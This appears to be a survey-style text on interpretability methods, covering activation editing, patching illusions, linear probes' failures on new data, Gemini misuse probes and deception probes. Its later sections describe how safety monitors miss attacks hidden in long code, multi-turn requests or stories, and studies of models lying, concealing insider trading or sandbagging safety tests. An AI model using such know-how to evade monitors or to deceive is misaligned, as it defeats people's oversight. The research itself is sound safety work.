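The old probe no longer works, but a new one could still get three of the four right by labelling only (3, 3) as true. Researchers therefore often train a new probe after each removal and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing. Here a second round would remove the direction (1, 1) and leave every activation at (0, 0), which would also destroy the information about the topic.

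Adding a direction is called steering:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is often a difference of means, and α scales it. With v = (2, 0) and α = 1, the activation of the false statement about a city moves from (−1, −1) to (1, −1), which is the activation of the true statement about a city. With α = 3, it moves to (5, −1), which is unlike any of the four original activations.

If steering along a direction changes the answer, the direction can influence the output, but the model may not rely on it in ordinary runs. If removing the direction changes the answer, the model needed something the edit removed. If removal changes nothing, the model may not use the information, or it may have a second copy, just as deleting one of two sentences that give the same date from the prompt leaves the answer unchanged.

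The third edit, activation patching, copies an activation from another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the activation at one place in the model. They then run the model on the Colosseum prompt and insert the saved activation at the same place. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that place matters for recalling where a landmark is.

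It is also possible to patch a single direction v of length 1 and leave the rest of the activation alone:

h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h)v

The edited activation then has the source prompt's value along v and its own values in all other directions.

Patching helped find what the bracket models did use. The researchers corrupted an input and restored the original activations at one point after another. Performance did not recover when they restored the activations before the second layer's attention, but it recovered fully when they restored them just after it.

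### Removing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT needs grammatical information to predict words. For each property, they repeatedly trained a linear probe and removed the directions it used, until a new probe scored within one point of always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations from BERT's last layer to the part of BERT that predicts words.

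Removing hundreds of directions does damage whatever they represent. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. (This is so high because the words were visible in the input.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, out of 768 | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after removing the property |
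|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The probe for the start of a phrase was right 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information made word prediction slightly better. Part of speech clearly mattered for word prediction. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech classes lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than five. In a second experiment, which hid the words BERT had to predict, removing part of speech cut its accuracy on conjunctions from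 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of".

Elazar and colleagues report almost no correlation between how accurately a probe detects a property and how important that property is for word prediction, but six properties are too few to establish this. They also measure importance as the whole fall in word accuracy when a property is removed. By this measure, grammatical relations are the most important property, although removing 738 random directions reduced accuracy nearly as much. If importance means the damage beyond the random control, the figures in the table give a rank correlation of about 0.6, which is also too uncertain to rely on. The phrase-boundary result is stronger evidence because it shows directly that a property can be easy to detect but unnecessary for word prediction.

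However, phrase boundaries were unnecessary only at the last layer. With the words hidden, removing phrase boundaries from some of the middle layers reduced accuracy, though only slightly for the start of a phrase. BERT may use this information early and then carry it into later layers.

To check whether they had removed more than they intended, the researchers also gave the removed labels back as an extra input and retrained the word-prediction part. Accuracy returned to between 92% and 98% for every property except grammatical relations. It reached only 74% there, evidently because removing 738 of 768 directions had destroyed other information too.

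### A probe's direction can be a mixture

A single probe may combine information the model uses with information it ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to decompose a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. The model was instructed to be deceptive while judging factual statements as true or false.

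Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways: by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and by how steeply the model's choice between "True" and "False" depended on them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. To remove a set of features S, they subtracted

h′ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ

where the sum runs over S, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength in the activation. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many they removed. Features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and random ones 1%.

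The shared features had an advantage, because the researchers chose them partly for their effect on the output. When they chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, to 12.2% against 8.5%. But the features that only the probe identified shifted the probe's own score about five times as much as the shared features did. A probe's score can therefore change a lot while the model's behaviour changes little.

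### Repairing wrong answers

A model can fail to use information it contains even when using it would have given the right answer. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave language models a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one noun. They drew new pairs each time, so the models could not know the answer from training.

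The researchers trained linear probes to predict the correct action word from the activation at the end of the question, then looked only at questions the model had answered wrongly. Across 14 models, the probes recovered the right word in about 32% of these cases on average, and in 65% for the best model, compared with 12.5% for picking at random from the eight listed words. To check that the probes were not just detecting which words were on the list, they kept the list fixed and asked about each noun in turn. The probes' predictions generally followed the noun in the question.

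They then tried to repair the answers by steering. If the model answered e and the probe predicted c, they added a push from the average activation for e towards the average for c:

h′ = h + 0.5‖h‖ · (μ_c − μ_e) / ‖μ_c − μ_e‖

The push is half as long as the activation. The edit does nothing when the probe and the model agree, and it never uses the correct answer. On a harder version of the task, with six pairs and 256 distracting tokens, the edit raised accuracy on all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 points. The results for five of them were as follows.

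| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Repaired by a random push | Repaired by a push towards the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 8% | 94% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 6% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 18% | 100% |

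The random push had the same length and acted at the same layer, so the improvement depends on the push's direction. The last column helps distinguish failures of the probe from failures of the push. On DeepSeek-Coder, even a push towards the correct answer repaired only 18% of mistakes, so a better probe would not have helped much at that layer. The repair also made between 3% and 36% of the correct answers wrong, depending on the model.

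It is still unclear why the models failed to use the information. Ravulapalli and colleagues found that later layers were no less sensitive to it when the model made a mistake, which counts against one possible explanation. The task is artificial, with one-word answers, and they chose the layer to edit separately for each model. With a fixed layer and strength, the same kind of edit repaired at most 19% of mistakes on four small models outside the Pythia family. They cite two other studies from 2026 in which similar edits failed to correct hallucinations and errors on a clinical task.

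### Predicting the effect of an edit

Testing every direction by intervention takes a lot of computation, so it would help if a probe's weights or SHAP scores could predict the results. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder to turn activations from film reviews into 32,768 features, then trained a linear probe on these features to predict whether a review was positive.

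They then applied SHAP to the probe. The scores therefore describe how much each feature contributed to the probe's prediction, and say nothing about the words of the review. For a linear probe, the SHAP score of feature j is

φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

where wⱼ is the probe's weight, xⱼ is the feature's strength in this review and μⱼ is its average strength in a background sample of 100 reviews. To get one score per feature, the researchers averaged over 2,000 other reviews.

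Next, they strengthened each of 116 features in turn while GPT-2 ran and measured the resulting change in the logit difference ("wonderful" minus "awful"). The table shows rank correlations with that change.

| Predictor | Direction of the effect | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weight | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| SHAP score | −0.05 | 0.26 |

Probe weights gave some indication of whether strengthening a feature would make GPT-2 more positive or more negative, and SHAP gave none. SHAP was somewhat better at predicting the size of the effect.

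The averaging probably explains much of SHAP's failure to predict direction. Suppose a feature has a weight of +0.5 and an average strength of 2.0 in the background sample and 1.9 in the other reviews. Its average SHAP score is 0.5 × (1.9 − 2.0) = −0.05, although strengthening the feature would raise the probe's score. The negative sign comes from a small chance difference between the two samples. In line with this, SHAP scores for individual reviews predicted direction better than the averages did, though still weakly.

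The evidence is also thin, coming from one small model, one layer and one task. When the researchers repeated the test with ten random draws of 20 features, none of the correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests, although the average correlation for probe weights and direction was still 0.32. At most, the study supports one way of interpreting a probe over another. It did not test SHAP on the words of a prompt.

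### Edited activations can be unnatural too

Just as masking a word can produce text unlike anything in the training data, editing an activation can produce one that no text would. For example, if all natural activations for some class lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both qualify. But copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the range because it is about 1.41 from (0, 0). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to prove that patching individual numbers will eventually produce activations outside the natural range, for almost any shape of that range. The paper also measures such shifts in real models with three common kinds of edit.

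An unnatural activation is harmless if the later layers ignore the unnatural part, because the model then behaves as it would have without it. Grant and colleagues call a shift away from natural activations pernicious when it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. The model may then give the answer the researcher expected, but through a mechanism it never uses on ordinary inputs.

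### The patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen with a network small enough to check by hand. It turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes the output

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

so the output always equals x. The third number carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero.

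If we run the network on x = 1 and patch from x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0), rescaled to length 1, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch used the variation in the first number to raise the second from 0 to 2, while the third number, which normally determines the output, stayed at 1. A researcher could therefore wrongly conclude from this result that they had found where the network stores its input.

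Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. Earlier work had identified parts of the model that track which name came first. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the answer as intended. They applied it in two places and measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name.

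| What they patched | In one MLP layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The direction the search found | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next weights ignore | 14% | 128% |

(Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name. A negative figure means that the patch made it slightly more confident in the right one.)

Copying the MLP layer's full activation had no useful effect, but copying a single direction within it had a large one. Removing the part of that direction that cannot influence the output by itself eliminated most of the effect. In the residual stream, the effect survived the same removal, and Makelov and colleagues take the direction there to be a genuine representation of the order of the names.

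Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for an illusion also rejects genuine directions. In the three-number network, the obviously genuine direction is (0, 0, 1), and the output weights ignore the part of it equal to (0, −0.4, 0.8). Without that part, patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so four-fifths of the effect disappears and the genuine direction would count as an illusion under the proposed test.

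Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a part that shifts the preference by half can matter even if it seldom changes the answer alone. Even if the effect were strong, Wu and colleagues would regard it as a fact about the geometry of the model's activations rather than an illusion.

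The calculation with (0, 0, 1) shows that losing most of the effect is not enough to identify an illusion, but it does not explain why patching the whole MLP activation failed. Any direction that changes the output may be useful for controlling the model. But a pathway that is inactive on normal inputs does not explain how the model normally answers, whether or not we call it an illusion.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how serious the risk is by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed exactly which edits depended on them. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", distributed alignment search readily found the planted pathways. For three of the four kinds of pathway, the planted pathways produced most of the effect in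 81% to 100% of the search's successes.

Keeping edits close to natural activations would not have solved this. On the same task, two standard measures of distance from natural activations had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46 for detecting the misleading successes. An AUROC below 0.5 means the misleading edits tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

Liu and Chen also tested the original models, with nothing planted. After each successful edit, they reran the model while holding later neurons within their normal range for that answer, and measured how much of the preference for the answer disappeared. For standard edits, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was a restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B that could not use the most obvious directions. It seldom succeeded, but about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement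 depended on such neurons. However, the check detected at most 2.6% of planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

These results suggest that the risk comes mainly from searching for a direction by its effect, because the search can find any pathway that produces that effect. A probe's direction is learned from natural activations, so patching along it is a fairer test, although the edited activation can still be unnatural.

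### What is changed and what is read

A researcher can choose what to change in a model separately from what to measure. Perturbation and probing look like opposites because most studies use them in their simplest forms.

| | Measure the output | Measure an activation |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | Ordinary use of the model | Probing |
| Change the input | Leave-one-out, LIME, SHAP | Perturbed masking |
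| Change an activation | Removal, steering, patching | Probing a later layer after removal |

*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes perturbed masking, a method for finding which words BERT relates to each other. The researcher masks one word and saves its activation, then masks a second word as well and measures how much the first word's activation changes. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", they could mask "was", then add a mask on either "chef" or "store". If masking "chef" changes the activation more than masking "store" does, BERT's representation at "was" depends more on "chef". Repeating this for every pair of words gives a table of influences, which an algorithm can use to build a syntax tree.

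This method needs no trained probe, so there is no risk that a probe has learned the grammar itself. Masks are also less of a problem here than in most language models, because BERT is trained to fill in masked words. But like a probe's score, the table shows only what affects an activation, and BERT might not use the resulting tree to predict anything.

Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, then trained new probes on the layers above. When the words were visible, these probes scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers had largely restored the information in a form a linear probe could detect, so removing a property from one layer does not guarantee that it stays absent from later ones.

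A researcher could combine several of these measurements to study the hint towards option C. Suppose the hint raises the share of C answers from 20% to 80%. The researcher would run each question with and without the hint and check that the probe's score differs. They would then rerun the hinted version, patching the probe's direction at the last prompt token with its value from the run without the hint. If the share of C answers fell to 30%, and patching random directions left it near 80%, most of the hint's effect would depend on that direction before the model had written any reasoning. If the share stayed at 80%, the hint must be able to affect the answer another way, for example because later tokens can still attend to the hint.

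## How well probes work on new kinds of data

Researchers usually test a probe on held-out examples from the same dataset they trained it on. Suppose the probe for the hinted answer C was trained on 1,600 history questions and gets 85% of another 400 history questions right. It could do much worse on law questions, because a pattern that was more common with C in the history questions may be missing from the law questions or be more common with other answers.

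Researchers have studied this problem most closely with truth probes, which use a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. A reliable truth probe could flag a false answer even when the text sounds confident.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell trained it on activations from five layers each of OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. To check that the probe did not depend on the topic, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, where it did fairly well. Burns and colleagues (2022) used a method that needs no truth labels. It takes pairs of statements with opposite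 truth values and looks for a direction along which the two activations in each pair are far apart.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe on a larger model, LLaMA-30b. At layer 56, its accuracy on new topics ranged from 73% for animals to 97% for capitals, a topic that overlapped with the training data. These figures are slightly inflated because they kept the best of ten probes for each topic. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

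| What the probe learned from | Accuracy on negated science facts | Accuracy on negated statements about companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements on the other topics | 37.3% | 46.0% |
| Ordinary statements on all topics, plus negated statements from the other column's topic | 56.8% | 62.9% |

An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, so the probe must have detected something that tends to accompany truth in ordinary statements and falsehood in negated ones. It may have detected how well the words go together, since "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" are related whether or not the sentence contains "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, measured a related pattern in LLaMA-2-70B, using statements about which country a city is in. The correlation between the probability the model gave a statement and the statement's truth was 0.85 for ordinary statements and −0.63 for negated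 ones. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model still rates France as the most likely country.

This can mislead a probe. For example, suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 3 if the city and country match and −3 if they don't. The table gives the scores of two difference-of-means probes, where a positive score means "true".

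| Statement | Activation | Score after training on the first two rows | Score after training on all four rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |

The probe trained only on ordinary statements misclassifies both negated ones, even though the activations encode which statements are true. Across all four statements, the second number has the same average for true and false statements, so a probe trained on all four gives it no weight.

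Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on other datasets. On the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. The probability of the text cannot fully explain this accuracy, because probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable.

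The probes also worked better on new data when the model was larger. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" statements and "smaller than" statements, while in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction. All these models come from one family, so size is a more plausible cause than in most comparisons of small and large models.

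The evidence that the direction represents truth itself is weaker. When Marks and Tegmark steered the 13-billion-parameter model along a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations, false Spanish translations moved 85% of the way to being treated as true. But a direction learned from likely and unlikely text, with no factual claims in it, moved them 70% of the way. Marks and Tegmark also used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so their probes could be detecting what people commonly believe.

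Bürger and colleagues (2024) addressed the negation problem by using two dimensions instead of one, with a separate direction for polarity (whether a sentence affirms or denies something). They reported 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements. This result supports Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism of the early probes but not the stronger conclusion that the activations contain no general signal of truth.

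### Changing the style, the subject or the source

A new dataset usually differs from the old one in several ways at once, so researchers can't tell from a fall in accuracy which difference caused it. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested three kinds of change separately. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on the American medical licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four registers, or styles of writing: a textbook, a patient's question, a clinician's abbreviated notes and casual internet English.

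In one study, researchers asked four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was correct, and trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the question. On new questions in textbook style, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.775.

| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Register | 0.10 |
| Corpus, to medical questions from the MMLU benchmark | 0.12 |
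| Corpus, to MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, the probes' AUROC was 0.52 to 0.60, not far above guessing. To find out why, Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of its questions in the format of MedQA without changing the answers. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.561 to 0.559. They also calculated that the effects of specialty and register together were too small to explain the fall. The remaining explanation is how the questions were written, and perhaps how tempting the wrong answers were, but the study did not test this directly.

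The gap between the register and corpus results may be smaller than the table suggests. For each register, the researchers reported the layer that did best on that register's test questions, while for a new corpus they kept the layer they had chosen on MedQA. Under other rules for choosing the layer, scores fell by 0.08 to 0.16 when the register changed, which could match or exceed the fall on MMLU but not the one on MedMCQA.

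Training on all four registers recovered about 0.06 of the AUROC lost on the three non-textbook registers, which suggests that part of the problem was a lack of variety in the training data. The probes still systematically rejected correct statements that contained an explicit negation.

The probes had little advantage over the models' own judgments of whether an answer was correct. Mishra and colleagues measured those judgments by the probability the model gave to "Yes" relative to "No". The probe beat this measure by 0.04 to 0.05 on the two smaller models, but on the two larger ones the difference was at most 0.01. The probe's scores were also poor as probabilities, differing from the actual share of correct answers by 0.34 on average. A standard correction reduced this error to 0.135.

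### Recognising the problem or the corpus

A probe can do well on a mixed test set by detecting which group an example belongs to. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, nine of which work, and ten for a hard problem, one of which works. A probe that gives every program for the easy problem the same high score and every program for the hard one the same low score has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it can't tell working programs from broken ones within either problem.

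Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found a milder version of this in practice. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each one was correct. The researchers trained probes on the activation just before this answer to predict whether the program would pass its tests and whether the model's verdict was right. They compared the probes with the model's confidence, measured by the probability of its answer.

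| Model and what the probe predicts | AUROC, same programming language | AUROC, new language | Confidence, new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, program passes | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder, verdict is right | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.643 |
| gpt-oss, program passes | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss, verdict is right | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.536 |

Switching between Python, C++ and Java lowered the probes' scores by between 0.09 and 0.17, but left the models' confidence almost unaffected. When the researchers compared only programs for the same problem, the scores of every method for predicting whether a program would pass fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 in a new language. Much of the success in the table therefore came from recognising difficult problems, which is useful for deciding where to run more tests but gives little help in choosing among several programs for the same problem.

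Changing the benchmark hurt verdict prediction more. For both models, probes trained on the algorithmic puzzles in LiveCodeBench fell to an AUROC of about 0.48 on BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that use software libraries. Probes that predicted whether a program would pass transferred better. For Qwen3-Coder, the transferred probe scored 0.656 on BigCodeBench, close to the 0.688 of a probe trained there.

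Campos and colleagues also tried to make probes more robust with distributed alignment search, which finds directions by their effect on the output. A probe limited to six such directions predicted Qwen3-Coder's verdicts in a new language with an AUROC of 0.728, versus 0.668 for the ordinary probe. On gpt-oss it did slightly worse than the ordinary probe, so causal evidence about a direction does not guarantee that it will work on new data.

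Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, found that the source of a text can also be a shortcut. They trained probes on activations from seven embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, to predict how well people write in a foreign language. The 6,049 texts covered seven languages and came from nine corpora, with labels from the CEFR, the European scale from A1 for beginners to C2. They scored the probes with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large errors more than small ones.

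| | Texts from the training corpora | Texts from a corpus left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Average probe | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Text-only model using the lengths of texts, sentences and words | 0.446 | 0.336 |

On a new corpus, the probes lost most of their advantage over three simple measures of length. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suspect that the probes relied on language and topic. Of the 806 Italian texts, 775 were at proficiency level A2 or B1, so a probe could guess the level fairly well just by detecting Italian. Writers in one English corpus had all answered the same question, so the topic could also have been a clue. The corpora also had different raters, who may have caused some of the errors by applying the same scale differently.

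### When a new model replaces the old one

Developers often release several models trained from the same base model, and retraining every probe for each one takes work. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether a probe for harmful requests trained on a base model still works on models derived from it. The study used four base models from the Qwen and Llama families. Each had a chat version and a distilled version, and the distilled version was trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

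The training data came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. For example, it includes questions about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program) and how to kill a person. The probes for the base models had an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931 on held-out types of prompt. Applying the same probes unchanged to the successors shifted the AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027.

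This happened even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. If the rotation were the only change, and both classes formed equal round clouds, a 30° rotation would leave the probe with cos 30°, or 87%, of the available separation. On the distilled models the probes kept 88% to 98%. One reason may be that a linear probe responds only to changes along its own direction, so part of the rotation does not affect its score.

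Changing the prompts lowered the probes' AUROC more than changing the model did. Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, which contains toxic requests and benign ones that sound harmful. On the base models, the AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840. A text-only classifier that counted short sequences of letters scored 0.728 on XSTest and 0.640 on OR-Bench, so the probe's lead over it on OR-Bench fell to 0.03 for one model.

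At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful. Thresholds also transferred badly. With a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

### Screening prompts to Gemini

Google uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to try to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe reuses activations the model already computes, so it costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to check each prompt.

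The hardest change was from short prompts to very long ones. The researchers hid harmful requests in large amounts of code, and their ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The simplest probe uses mean pooling, which averages the scores of all the tokens. If an attack of 50 tokens scores 10 per token, and the rest of a 900,000-token prompt scores −1 per token, the average is −0.999, almost the same as it would be without the attack. This kind of probe missed 99% of the long attacks.

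One alternative, MultiMax, takes the highest token score for each of several heads and adds them up:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

where yⱼ is the activation at token j after a small neural network has transformed it, and vₕ is a direction learned for head h. A long prompt can no longer dilute the attack, but it offers hundreds of thousands of chances for a harmless token to score highly by accident. A compromise, the rolling-window probe, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

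| Detector | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, switched to MultiMax after training | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Rolling-window probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
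| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to check the text | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

(The weighted error combines nine test sets. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.)

The rolling-window probe was trained only on shorter prompts, yet it performed nearly as well as the probe trained on long ones, which cost 22 times as much to train. It missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, which start innocently and become harmful over several messages, even though its training data included such conversations. The text-only monitor missed about half as many.

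Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. No detector was secure against deliberate evasion. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the rolling-window probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

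### When one case in 1,000 is real

False alarms matter so much because attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and a probe catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are attacks, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real attacks.

In general, if r is the share of real cases, s the share of them the probe catches and f the share of other cases it flags, then

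share of alarms that are real = s·r / (s·r + f·(1 − r))

For half of the alarms in this example to be real, the probe could flag at most about 0.095% of harmless prompts. AUROC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how common the real cases are. The example probe's AUROC would be at least 0.94, which looks excellent.

The same calculation applies to the Gemini detectors. On short prompts, the rolling-window probe caught 91.4% of attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary traffic. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 12% of its alarms would be real. Flash caught the same share of attacks but flagged only 0.3% of ordinary traffic, so about 23% of its alarms would be real at that attack rate.

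A second monitor helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the probe. Suppose it also catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs, and it examines the probe's 1,094 alarms. If the two monitors' errors are independent, about 90 real attacks and 10 false alarms remain, so 90% of the final alarms are real. But if both monitors wrongly flag harmless questions about computer security, many more false alarms will remain.

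### What the labels for deception mean

To train a deception probe, researchers need examples in which they know the model is being deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, created them with the paired honest and deceptive instructions that Bajwa and Poesio later reused. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probes on Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on other situations, including ones in which the model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety test.

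Each training label records which instruction the model received. The probe gets no activations from the instruction tokens, but attention can carry information about the instruction to later tokens. A probe could therefore separate the training examples perfectly by detecting an instruction to deceive, and then miss a model that deceives without being told to.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses Liars' Bench, a dataset with a stricter definition of lying. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This definition rules out honest mistakes but still depends on the instruction, so the study also tests its probes on kinds of lies they were not trained on.

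In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on models that lie without being told to. Cooney trained 13 reasoning models to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite, then checked their written reasoning for evidence of the belief. The study compared two activation probes, a detector based on the model's output probabilities, and a text-only judge that read the model's reasoning. When prompts told models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. On the 13 models trained to lie, both probes and the probability-based detector did much worse. The judge still performed well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.82. The comparison favours the judge, because Cooney selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning.

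A probe for false statements would not catch all deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably mislead people without stating anything false. For example, a car dealer who is asked about past accidents can mislead a buyer by truthfully replying that the car passed its inspection last week.

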